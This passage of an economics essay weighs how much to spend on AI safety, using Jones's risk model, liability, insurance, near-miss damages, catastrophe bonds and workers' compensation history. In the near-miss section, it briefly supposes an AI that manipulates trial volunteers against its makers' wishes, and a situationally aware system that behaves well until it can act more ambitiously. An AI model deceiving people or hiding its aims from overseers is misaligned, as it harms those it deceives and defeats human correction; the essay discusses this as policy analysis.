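|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8 |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
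| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A statistical life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |
| Future people count, as many as are alive today | 29.5 |

The main case gives no weight to people not yet born. Counting one future generation the size of the present one nearly doubles the best amount to spend. In the main case, the best amount falls to zero if either the fraction of the risk that can be removed or the effect of spending is one-fifth as large, because each dollar then reduces the risk too little to be worth spending.

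Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random, with the risk between 0% and 2%. The recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. The average rose to 18.4% when he counted one future generation, and to 20.7% when he ignored future people but allowed risks of up to 10%.

The published chapter concludes more cautiously that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios, even without valuing future generations. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts that spending at more than $310 billion a year.

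Jones has taken leave from Stanford to join the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of Anthropic, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. He wrote the paper before the move, as Platypus Economics points out, but he now works for a company with a stake in how much others spend on safety and who pays.

### What the money would have to achieve

The draft's recommendations look too high on its own assumptions. In the main case, Jones values removing all the removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would total 158% of a year's GDP, more than twice that value, and would remove only two thirds of the removable risk. The $10 million figure leads to the same conclusion. Spending a year's GDP would cost each person about $85,000 and lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth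 only $25,000.

The problem seems to be a mismatch of units. The short version of the argument spreads the $100,000 over the years until the danger arrives, but the full model appears to compare the whole value of the lives at stake with a single year's spending, even though the spending continues for ten years. Correcting only this mismatch reduces the recommended spending to zero in every row of the table that ignores future people, and to just under 3% of GDP in the row that counts them. Raising the risk to 5% brings it back up to about 8% of GDP, even for people who care only about themselves.

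Spending 1% of GDP is therefore justified only if the risk is well above 1%, if we give some weight to future people, or if the risk can be reduced more cheaply than the draft assumes. None of these conditions is implausible, but the conclusion is less robust than it appears from the simulations.

The break-even point can be calculated without the model. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 a person. If a life is valued at $10 million, this spending breaks even when it lowers everyone's risk of death by 0.085 percentage points, which is about a twelfth of a 1% risk or a sixtieth of a 5% risk. In slides from August 2025, Jones describes a smaller sum, $100 billion or a third of 1% of GDP, as straightforward to justify. One year of that costs about $280 a person and has to lower the risk by about 3 in 100,000 to break even.

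An extra $1 billion costs each American about $3, so it has to lower the risk by only 3 in 10 million to be worth spending. If present spending is anywhere near $100 million, the argument for multiplying it by ten is much stronger than the argument for multiplying it by 3,000. Someone can accept the argument for a tenfold increase without settling the disputes about the larger one.

### Why markets and governments would underspend

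Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian government, has offered an explanation for why people might not spend more on safety even if it would be worth the money. In a May 2026 lecture, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026), he argues that reducing the risk of extinction benefits society far more than it benefits the company or government that pays for it.

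He explains this partly by applying the familiar argument about externalities and public goods to countries. About one in 300 people live in Australia, so if it paid to make extinction less likely, nearly all the lives it protected would be in other countries. Each government therefore has reason to hope that another will pay.

Future people are in the weakest position because they cannot vote, sue, buy insurance or compensate anyone for protecting them. According to Leigh, their interests affect policy only through the values of people alive now. Politicians also get little credit for prevention, because when it works, nothing happens. Insurers can price house fires from long records, but there is no such record for human extinction, so governments may underestimate the danger.

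This is a problem for the view that the task is to make unsafe AI expensive. A legislature that underestimates a danger, or leaves it to other countries, will set the charge too low or not set one, and companies acting rationally would then spend too little on safety. Leigh's argument supports charging companies for the danger they create, but it also gives reasons to doubt that governments will do so without pressure from people who care about more than their own costs.

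*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) addresses underinvestment in AI safety by asking how much risk a benevolent planner, deciding for everyone, would accept in return for very fast economic growth. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction.) The paper studies AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people, including cases in which it takes over decisions from humans and its goals conflict with human survival.

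Their answer depends on whether greater wealth goes on making life better. They measure the benefit of consuming C as

u = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ),

where C is a multiple of what people need to survive, and θ measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption fades. When θ is greater than 1, the benefit has an upper limit. Suppose people consume 10 times the minimum and AI would raise this to 1,000 times. With θ at 2, their wellbeing rises from 0.9 to 0.999, and in a simple one-off gamble they should accept at most a 10% chance of death to get it. With θ at 1, where the formula becomes a logarithm, it rises from 2.3 to 6.9, and they should accept a chance as high as 67%.

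Growiec and Prettner think values of θ above 1 fit the evidence on individuals better. At those values, their planner would pay large sums to reduce the risk and would often prefer not to build such AI unless the risk could be eliminated. Even with θ at or below 1, the planner would still pay a lot for safety. They conclude that the world is massively underinvesting in AI safety.

Leigh attributes underinvestment mainly to incentives, whereas Growiec and Prettner also point to the people in charge. A few political leaders and chief executives may decide for everyone, and their careers suggest an unusual tolerance for risk. Growiec and Prettner report that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have put the chance of doom at roughly 10% to 25% while continuing to build. This matters for policy because a charge for harm corrects the behaviour of someone who ignores a stranger's loss, but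 does much less to restrain an executive who would also suffer in the disaster and still finds the gamble attractive.

### Doubts about the calculation

All of this depends on probabilities that nobody can measure. Growiec and Prettner list expert estimates that run from 0% to almost 100%. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Jones and Leigh both cite, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Lashkari quotes critics of that survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, who thinks its questions focus on how much to worry rather than on careful analysis of risks.

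Jones replies that the probability does not have to be anywhere near 90% before action makes sense, and Lashkari, despite his doubts, agrees that economists should not abandon an important problem for lack of data. These are fair reasons to attempt the calculation. But once the units are corrected, raising the risk from 1% to 5% raises the amount worth spending on selfish grounds from nothing to about 8% of GDP. How much to spend therefore depends mostly on guesses about the risk, even if those guesses are not needed to show that the question is serious.

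Leigh argues that deep uncertainty is a reason for more caution, because nobody can learn from an extinction and try again. Lashkari mentions a formal version of this idea, in which people choose the action with the best outcome under the most pessimistic probabilities they consider possible. However, the rule does not favour safety spending if one possibility is that the danger is high and money does nothing to reduce it, because the spending is a waste under that most pessimistic assumption.

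This raises doubt about whether money can buy safety at all. Lashkari notes that in the pandemic, the deaths and the costs of preventing them were both fairly clear, whereas with AI, people are less sure what they would be paying for. He observes that Jones's minimum of 1% of GDP is about as much as all American investment in AI. A field with a budget of around $100 million could not usefully absorb that much in a year or two, because it has far too few trained researchers.

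Money can pay for other things, though. A government could compensate companies for testing models longer, or a company could give up months of revenue, as in the delayed release described earlier. Jones's slides mention slowing down, and concentrating on narrower systems such as medical AI, as possible strategies. These measures do not need thousands of new experts, but they are hard to fit into Jones's model, which treats safety as something people buy alongside AI. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops.

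Slowing AI development would lead to more deaths if AI would cure diseases. In earlier work, Jones found that even quite risk-averse people might accept a 25% chance of extinction from AI if it also halved death rates, because for a selfish person a death from cancer is as bad as a death from AI. The $100,000 figure leaves out the lives lost through delay, which a full calculation would have to subtract. Counting those lives would weaken the case for delay more than the case for research and testing that can be done alongside development.

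The calculation also treats extinction as the sum of individual deaths, which Lashkari questions. Growiec and Prettner give a reason it may be worse. A population can recover from individual deaths because the survivors have children, but it cannot recover if everybody dies at once. Leigh describes a dispute among philosophers about future people. On one view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody who exists, so people who are never born lose nothing. On the other, extinction also destroys the value of all the good lives that would have followed.

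Adding up the deaths of people now alive gives a minimum that both views can accept, because both count those deaths as a loss. But this method omits catastrophes that leave people alive, such as mass unemployment and extreme concentrations of power, two of Lashkari's examples. Other critics object on moral grounds to putting a price on lives.

A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post accepts the price but objects that safety is poor value. The charity evaluator GiveWell recommends programmes that save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, while Jones's calculation uses $10 million, about 2,000 times as much. Impatient_Longtermist replies that Jones is using the standard that American agencies already apply to American lives, which makes his argument useful to policymakers. This reply explains why Jones chose that standard, but it doesn't show that safety is the best use of the money.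 However, the commenter's objection also applies to airbags, which cost $1.2 million per life saved, and few people conclude that cars should not have them. The objection matters more to a donor choosing freely among causes than to a government deciding what to require of an industry that creates a risk.

### What donors can and cannot pay for

A few wealthy people, some universities and some researchers who took the danger seriously were enough to start the field. Much the same group could plausibly raise spending to $1 billion a year, about ten times the rough estimate for 2024. The break-even test is easiest to pass at that level.

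Donors could not pay directly for $310 billion a year, or 1% of GDP. The annual report *Giving USA* estimates that Americans gave about $590 billion to charities of every kind in 2024, so $310 billion would take more than half of their giving. A developer that tried to fund a large part of that sum out of conscience would lose ground to its rivals. The money would have to come from taxes or from costs that the law imposes on every developer. Jones suggests taxing the specialised chips that AI companies use and spending the revenue on safety research.

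Voters would still have to support the tax. For people alive today, self-interest might be enough if they believed the risk was 5%. If they believed it was 1%, then under the corrected calculation they would have a selfish reason to support spending 1% of GDP only if safety costs less than Jones assumes. Otherwise, the extra support would have to come from concern for people who cannot pay, including those not yet born.

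## Liability and insurance as a price on unsafe AI

Courts can make developers pay for the harm their AI causes even if voters never agree on how much a country should spend on safety. A developer then sets its safety budget according to the damages it expects to pay. A judgment-proof developer will spend too little, because it ignores damages it could never pay.

### How a $500 million risk becomes a $40 million one

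In *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, Baker (2026) puts numbers on an example from the policy writer Dean Ball. In the example, someone uses an Anthropic model to carry out a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Ball took Anthropic to be worth $800 billion, so the victims' claims would be several times the company's value and would bankrupt it. He concluded that companies have little incentive to prevent catastrophes if prevention costs them money today.

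Baker accepts this account of the problem but thinks the incentive can be measured. If the attack has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening, the expected harm is $500 million. Baker assumes that the company can lose at most $400 billion, because a company that had to pay out half its market value would already be bankrupt. The company's own expected loss is therefore only $40 million, so it bears 8% of the expected harm (s in the earlier formula).

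He then calculates how much it would be worth spending on prevention, assuming that the first precautions reduce the risk more than later ones do.

| | As the company counts it | As society counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from the attack | $400 billion | $5 trillion |
| Expected loss with no precautions | $40 million | $500 million |
| Best amount to spend | $13.3 million | $35.2 million |
| Expected loss after spending it | $8.7 million | $8.7 million |

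These figures fit a rule under which every $20 million of spending cuts the chance of an attack by 90%. The company stops at $13.3 million because spending another dollar would save it less than a dollar. At that point, society still faces an expected loss of about $109 million. (Baker gives $122 million, which seems to include the company's own spending.) Another $21.9 million would reduce that loss by $100 million, but the company has no financial reason to spend it.

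The company ignores 92% of the harm but still spends more than a third of what society would want, because the first precautions are cheap. If cutting the risk to a tenth of its original level cost $100 million instead of $20 million, the company would spend nothing, while society would want it to spend about $106 million. Being judgment-proof therefore matters most for expensive precautions, such as a long delay.

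Baker may underestimate what the company has to lose. If a $400 billion judgment would destroy a company worth $800 billion, its owners would lose the whole $800 billion. They should then count an expected loss of $80 million, and under the same rule they would spend $19.3 million. Anthropic's expected valuation has since risen to more than $1 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Victims could collect much less than that, because a disaster would destroy much of the company's value along with its reputation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the share-sale filing, that the company has about $131 billion on hand.

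Baker also considers what would happen if a regulator forced the company to spend more, but each extra dollar bought only half as much safety. By the same arithmetic, it would then be worth spending about $45 million in total, which would leave $17 million in expected harm instead of $8.7 million. If companies know better than regulators which precautions work, this is a reason to give them a larger stake in the outcome and let them choose.

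All these figures assume that the victims win in court. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil doubts that they usually would under current American law, which generally requires them to prove negligence. When a driver hits somebody, he points out, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or the driver needed such a large car. Weil expects courts to treat AI similarly, asking whether the developer ran the standard tests but not whether it should have released the model. If victims would win only one case in four, the company in Baker's example would count $10 million and spend about $1.2 million.

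Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to frontier AI, as they do to blasting with dynamite or keeping tigers. This would give developers a reason to look for better precautions than the standard ones, or to wait until somebody found them. He accepts that developers would still underinvest in research that mostly benefits others, and that nobody could sue over election interference. A company whose published methods helped its rivals catch up would also not pay for the accidents if the leading developers then rushed out careless products.

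### What an insurer adds

A developer may have to pay damages years after the decision that caused the harm, or never. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) points out that insurance replaces that uncertain future cost with a certain one now.

Imagine a start-up whose AI agents manage other companies' files. It has a 1-in-100 chance each year of facing a $200 million claim, so its expected claims are $2 million a year. The insurer adds 50% for its costs, its profit and the chance that it has misjudged the risk, and charges $3 million. The insurer's auditors then find that the agents can delete files without a person's approval. If requiring approval would cut the chance of a claim to 1 in 400, the premium would drop to $750,000. The start-up will add the approval step if it costs less than the $2.25 million a year it would save.

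The insurer could also refuse to cover the start-up without the approval step, or refuse to pay a claim if the start-up had switched that step off. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?* suggests that cover for AI agents will increasingly depend on such approvals, limits on what agents may do, and records of what they did.

Insurance can also make people careless because someone else will pay for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurance can still reduce harm when companies already had too little reason to be careful. In his example of fire insurance, a homeowner who builds in brick gets nothing for protecting the neighbours' houses, but an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from every brick house. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance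 might be the key to making AI secure*, describe how America's first mutual fire insurer, founded in Philadelphia in 1752, encouraged brick construction and better firefighting equipment. An insurer that covered several AI developers could similarly profit from safety research that none of them would fund alone.

None of this works unless the developer is liable. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, commenting on a state report that had suggested insurance alone would make companies bear their costs. A company that expects to win every lawsuit has little reason to buy liability insurance, or to change its behaviour for a cheaper policy.

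Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that the usual case for strict liability assumes companies can insure against it and doesn't account for how expanding liability would affect that insurance. If insurers withdrew, strict liability would still make developers pay for more of the harm, but victims could collect only what the developers themselves could pay.

### The dispute over cyber insurance

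In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) predict that insurers will do little to make AI safer, because they did little to make computers more secure. In 2002, California passed a law requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Victims sued, and companies bought insurance against the lawsuits. By 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security was asking experts how to expand the market for this insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would use their claims records to find out which defences worked, then offer discounts to clients that adopted them.

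The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that most of the discounts for better security never came. Companies kept many attacks secret, and attackers changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. A surge in ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many premiums.

Insurers also struggled to tell careful clients from careless ones. They mostly relied on questionnaires, and a company could honestly answer that it required two-factor authentication while forgetting to require it for some old accounts. A thorough inspection would have caught this, but an insurer that insisted on one risked losing the client to a competitor. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a client's revenue and industry, so improving security did not make a policy cheaper.

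In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers can reduce a client's liability without reducing the harm. After an attack, lawyers provided by the insurer may discourage investigators from recording which safeguards were missing, in case the victims use the record in court. The client pays less, but neither the client nor the insurer learns how to prevent the next attack. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do better with self-driving cars, because crashes are visible and frequent enough to study. They are much less hopeful about harms such as AI-written malware, where the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

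Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk. He replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their clients' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual questionnaire, and they have agreed on basic defences that every client must have. He also thinks AI is easier to test than some earlier technologies. An insurer can cheaply attack a working AI system to see how it fails, which nobody could do with a nuclear power station. To stop insurers from spending on lawyers instead of safety, he proposes disclosure rules and strict liability, which would reduce the incentive to hide evidence of negligence.

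Trout argues that even crude premiums would help slow the race, because a developer that expanded faster would pay more. But a premium can slow the race without rewarding care. In the earlier example of two developers, a premium of 10 charged regardless of care would reduce both developers' profits, but each would still earn 25 more by being careless. Schwarcz and Wolff are therefore right about premiums based on size alone, though regular testing might allow insurers to set premiums more precisely.

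The growth of cyber insurance is a good reason to expect that businesses will eventually be able to buy AI insurance, but not that this insurance will make AI safer. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that worries about insuring AI liability are exaggerated, since cyber insurance also began with tiny amounts of cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. But according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a proper system for verifying what clients claimed.

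Both sides want governments to require more reporting from AI companies. Schwarcz and Wolff note that Congress did not pass a law requiring reports of attacks on critical infrastructure until 2022, two decades after California's law, partly because officials had expected insurers to collect the data.

### What insurers would cover in 2026

Insurers spent much of 2026 preparing to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. *The coverage gap* (2026) reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American had each asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard business policies. WR Berkley's wording would have excluded claims from "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. In January, a unit of Verisk, which writes the standard wording that most American commercial insurers use, published optional exclusions for generative AI.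 One version excludes bodily injury as well as claims such as defamation, while another still covers physical harm.

Most AI cover so far is "silent", meaning the policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes AI. The broker Aon puts the silent share at more than 90%, according to an October Wall Street Journal report published by the Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that brokers generally expect existing policies to pay for most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far. Silent cover can compensate victims, but an insurer that has not thought about a risk will not have charged more for it or asked the client to reduce it.

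Clients are resisting the exclusions through their brokers. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to look for other insurers. Exclusions might do some good, though, because a bank that has to bear the cost of its chatbot's mistakes has more reason to choose a safer model.

Specialist insurers such as Armilla and Testudo have begun to sell cover for AI, and the reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million against errors by AI models. That is less than half of the more than $110 million that a Minnesota solar company is seeking from Google because Google's AI search summaries included a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Testudo's chief executive told the Journal that the largest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells it. National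 Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes a similar warning from Anthropic's share sale documents that "no single insurer", and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Insurers' capacity to cover AI depends on how many losses occur at once, as well as on the size of each. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. But they cannot price the failure of one widely used model, which could produce thousands of claims at the same time. Insurers ordinarily rely on their clients having accidents at different times, so that premiums from many clients pay for the losses of a few. This does not work if most of their clients use the same three or four models.

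*You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*, in The Economist, argues that buyers and sellers of insurance cannot agree on a price because AI's dangers are too new and too poorly understood for anyone to calculate their probability. It also argues that nobody can insure against the most extreme outcomes, because the insurer would not be around to pay. CSIS cites an assessment in which generative AI failed three of the nine tests that insurers commonly use to decide whether they can cover a new risk, and came under strain on five others. The most serious failure was that insurers could not see which models their clients used or whether the clients' claimed safeguards existed.

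### Charging for near misses

Weil would address the judgment-proof problem by making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial cannot find enough volunteers, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The developer can afford to compensate them. But if the system deceived people against its makers' wishes, a more capable one might have done much worse. Weil would therefore add punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victims, to charge the developer for the catastrophe it risked.

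A hypothetical example shows how large these damages would have to be. A model has a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $10 million. It also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a near miss, with harm small enough for the developer to pay for. For the developer's expected punitive damages to equal the $10 million expected harm, the punitive damages for the near miss would have to be $10 million ÷ 1/1,000, or $10 billion.

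The same calculation simplifies to a rule that damages for each near miss should equal the harm from the catastrophe divided by the number of near misses expected per catastrophe. With 1,000 near misses expected, as here, the damages are $10 billion, which a company with $131 billion could pay. If only ten were expected, the damages would be $1 trillion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. The company could pay in full only if at least 77 near misses were expected per catastrophe.

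Weil recognises this limit and says that punitive damages are unlikely to work for the most extreme risks if there are only ten warnings per catastrophe. For human extinction, the damages would exceed the limit even with many warnings. If a statistical life is worth $10 million, the deaths of about 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3,400 trillion. With 1,000 near misses for each such catastrophe, a developer would owe $3.4 trillion per near miss. If warnings turn out to be rare, Weil suggests that governments may need to approve models in advance, as they do with drugs.

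Courts would also have to estimate how likely a given kind of near miss is to lead to a catastrophe, even though no such catastrophe has ever happened. If the estimate were off by a factor of ten, the damages would be too. American law generally reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and it has no precedent for basing them on harm that might have happened but did not. Weil's proposal would therefore probably need new legislation.

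The proposal could also encourage concealment. A developer has far more to gain from hiding a near miss that would cost it $10 billion than one that would cost it a few million. It might also train its model to avoid small, visible failures without removing the underlying danger. Weil warns that a system that understood its situation could behave well until it could do something much more ambitious. Such a system would be especially dangerous and give few warnings. His method works best where small and large failures have the same causes and outsiders can see the small ones.

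### Making developers pay for one another's accidents

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all of it, the other frontier developers should have to pay the rest. In Ball's example, there are five developers, and each can lose at most $400 billion, as Baker assumes. Together they could pay $2 trillion, which would raise the share of the harm the industry could cover from 8% to 40%.

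The developer that causes the accident still loses only $400 billion, so its own incentive to be careful does not change directly, but its rivals' incentives do. If each rival also has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing such an attack, each exposes the developer to another $40 million of expected loss. The developer would benefit from paying up to that much to remove the danger from any one of them. Friedman expects developers to respond by sharing safety tools and agreeing to outside audits, and suggests that lawmakers exempt such agreements from competition law.

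Friedman would divide the bill according to each developer's risk, which a formula might estimate from the developer's computing power, model size and AI revenue. But these inputs measure how much a developer does, not how carefully. As with premiums based on size, a developer that added an expensive safeguard would still owe the same share.

To limit moral hazard, Friedman suggests that the other developers should pay only after the one responsible has run out of money. He would consider exceptions, such as when that company is close to a breakthrough in safety, or when its collapse would leave its staff and technology with less careful owners. Every exception would weaken the incentive to be careful, since a company that expected its rivals to save it would have less to lose. He suggests making the company repay them over time. He also points out that companies that can't pay the damages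 they owe already create moral hazard, but the public currently bears the loss.

A more serious problem is that one accident would bankrupt every frontier developer, including any that had been careful. In Ball's example, each of the other four developers would owe over $1 trillion.

A mutual insurer could give developers firmer control over one another, because members would sign contracts with it. Cristian Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose one for frontier developers that would enforce safety standards, review members' accidents and pool their safety research. They complain that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without experts investigating what went wrong. Kvist co-founded the company that Trout works for, so they have a commercial interest in the growth of AI insurance.

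The two-developer example shows why the standards matter. Each careless developer causes an expected harm of 40. Suppose a mutual paid for all the harm and split the bill equally. A developer that was careless while its rival was careful would earn 70, pay 20 and keep 50, more than the 45 it would earn by being careful. If both were careless, each would earn 50, pay 40 and keep only 10. Each would still gain by cheating, but both would do much better under inspections that stopped cheating. Without the mutual, each earned 50 when both were careless and had no financial reason to want inspections.

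Trout thinks a mutual would be independent enough to carry out such inspections because no single member would control its board. Without one, he expects the largest companies to insure themselves through pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and can hardly act as a check on it. But excluding members arbitrarily would break American competition law, so a mutual would need clear standards that it could defend in court.

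*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also recommends a mutual, partly because it would add to the cover available. But a mutual's money comes mainly from its members. If five developers each contributed $10 billion, the mutual would have $50 billion, or 1% of the damage in Ball's example. All five might also need the money at once if attackers found a weakness their models shared. A mutual is therefore more promising as an inspector than as a source of compensation for the largest disasters.

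### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes, would bring in money from outside the AI industry. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a scheme in which investors put money into a separate fund and a developer pays them a high return every year. If a specified kind of disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money.

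The proposal assumes that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year and would demand another 8% to 12%, four to six times the expected loss, for taking on such an uncertain risk. The developer would therefore pay 10% to 14% of the fund each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support a fund of between about $350 million and $500 million. The article suggests that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion is a thousandth of the damage in Ball's example, and investors have to provide all the money in advance.

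The bonds might still encourage safety, because riskier developers would pay more. An independent index would rate each developer's precautions, much as credit agencies rate borrowers. If a bad rating doubled a developer's payment, the developer would pay another $10 million a year. That could be enough to make it run more tests, but would not justify the $300 million delay in the earlier example.

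The contract would also have to define a disaster. The fund could pay only after a court awarded damages, which would be accurate but slow. It could pay as soon as a measurable event occurred, such as an AI system gaining access to a certain amount of resources. That would be much faster, but it is hard to know in advance which events will matter. Or it could pay once losses across the industry passed a set level, which would avoid arguments about blame but spread the cost of one developer's carelessness over the others.

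Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. A serious AI disaster would probably make AI shares fall, so investors would lose money on bonds covering AI disasters just as their other investments lost value. They could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. According to AI Frontiers, a failure to sell the bonds would suggest that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also refuse to buy because they could not assess the danger. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* identifies this as a practical limit on the bonds, since developers know far more about their systems than potential investors do.

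### Making insurance compulsory

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy full insurance, because it would be paying for damages that would otherwise fall on somebody else. In Baker's example, a policy for the whole $5 trillion would cost at least $500 million if the insurer charged only the expected loss, but it would save the company only $40 million in expected damages. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* therefore recommends that governments require catastrophe insurance. A mandate would also stop the safest developers from dropping out and leaving insurers with only the riskiest clients, which should keep premiums lower.

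No insurer could sell the $5 trillion of cover needed to close the gap. At the amounts insurers can offer, compulsory cover would affect small companies much more than large ones. Suppose the law required $500 million. A start-up with $20 million would pay premiums on 25 times as much harm as it could pay for from its own funds. A company worth $1 trillion could already pay $500 million, so the requirement would not increase what it stood to lose. It would still have to satisfy an outside inspector, which may be the main benefit of applying the requirement to the largest developers.

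Regulators would also have to decide how much cover each model needed. Weil says this means estimating the greatest harm a system would be likely to cause, which would require better methods of testing models. If no insurer would offer the required amount, the law would amount to a ban on the model. That would be the right result if insurers refused because they knew the model was too dangerous, but if they refused because they could not tell how dangerous it was, the law would stop safe models as well as dangerous ones.

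To avoid this, Trout suggests that governments could make insurers offer cover together through a joint underwriting company, as American insurers already do for nuclear power. He sees this as a fallback if developers fail to form a mutual, and expects it to charge them more than a mutual would. Some industry officials have instead asked the US government to take on part of the liability, according to the Journal's report. Victims might then receive more, but unless developers paid the government for the protection, taxpayers would bear the cost and developers would have no added reason to be careful.

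Insurers often combine several kinds of cover, so that one pays when another runs out. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* sketches such an arrangement for frontier AI. In Ball's example, the developer responsible might lose $400 billion, four rivals might add $1.6 trillion, and a successful market in catastrophe bonds might contribute another $5 billion. Victims or taxpayers would still bear almost $3 trillion of the damage.

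## What charging for harm has done outside AI

Nobody has yet charged AI developers for harm on a large scale, so evidence about the effects has to come from other fields. American employers have paid for most workplace injuries since the 1910s, and economists have studied how this affected accidents. They have also studied whether fines and payments weaken people's sense of obligation. If they do, a charge could make a company less careful by removing a moral motive for caution.

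### Paying for injuries at work

Around 1900, an American worker hurt on the job had to prove the employer was negligent to be compensated. Even then, the economic historian Price Fishback explains, the employer owed nothing if the worker had known of the danger when taking the job or had been partly at fault, or if a fellow worker had caused the accident. Only about half the families of workers killed on the job received anything. According to *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, accidents were so cheap for employers that American industry developed its methods with little regard for safety.

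Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states adopted workers' compensation laws, which made employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) calculates that under New Jersey's 1911 law, the family of a worker who had earned the average wage would receive payments worth $1,840, or about two and a half years' earnings. Before these laws, a death had cost an employer an average of $370, or about half a year's earnings, counting the families that got nothing. The average payment for a death therefore rose about fivefold, though it was still low for a life. For injuries of all kinds, workers' compensation paid between 1.7 and 4 times as much as the old system.

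Employers recovered some of this money by paying lower wages, especially to non-union workers. They still had a reason to prevent accidents, because insurers, at least to some extent, charged dangerous workplaces higher premiums.

Deaths in coal mines nevertheless went up. Fishback compared 23 coal-mining states between 1903 and 1930 and found that workers' compensation was associated with a 28% higher death rate, after allowing for differences in mining regulations, machinery and the price of coal. Another economist, Buffum, used a slightly different sample and found a 19% increase. Better reporting might explain part of the increase, although deaths are harder to hide than injuries.

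The results for other industries were better. Chelius studied 26 states between 1900 and 1940 and found that workers' compensation reduced deaths from machinery, most of which happened at work. Buffum reanalysed the same data in other ways and found a smaller reduction that might have been due to chance. He also found that railway accidents became less frequent after a 1906 federal law made it easier for injured workers to win negligence cases.

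Fishback and Kantor think the difference depends on how cheaply an employer could prevent accidents. Coal companies paid miners by the ton, so a miner who stopped to prop up the roof lost earnings, and he had less reason to stop once he could count on compensation. A supervisor might need a whole day to visit 60 men scattered through a mine, while a factory foreman could see that many in two hours. A factory owner could also put a guard over a blade, which would protect workers when nobody was watching. Coal companies introduced first-aid teams and more safety training, but found it cheaper to pay for the extra roof falls than to hire enough supervisors to prevent them.

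Using data on American workplaces from the early 1980s, Moore and Viscusi (1989) estimate that death rates would have been more than 20% higher without workers' compensation. This is compatible with Fishback's result, since they studied a later period and did not look only at coal mines. For injuries in general, however, *Workplace Safety Laws and Injury Rates* (Smitha et al.) lists several studies in which higher benefits went with higher injury rates. Workers may have taken less care because they expected compensation, or they may have reported more of their injuries.

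Trout calls workers' compensation a remarkable success because injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, as insurers' inspectors and engineers improved workplaces. But Econlib's *Job Safety* argues that richer workers demand safer jobs, and points out that deaths at work fell from 37 per 100,000 workers in 1933 to 18 in 1970 while average income roughly tripled. A long national decline can't separate the effect of workers' compensation from that of rising incomes. Comparisons between states are better evidence because the states changed their laws at different times.

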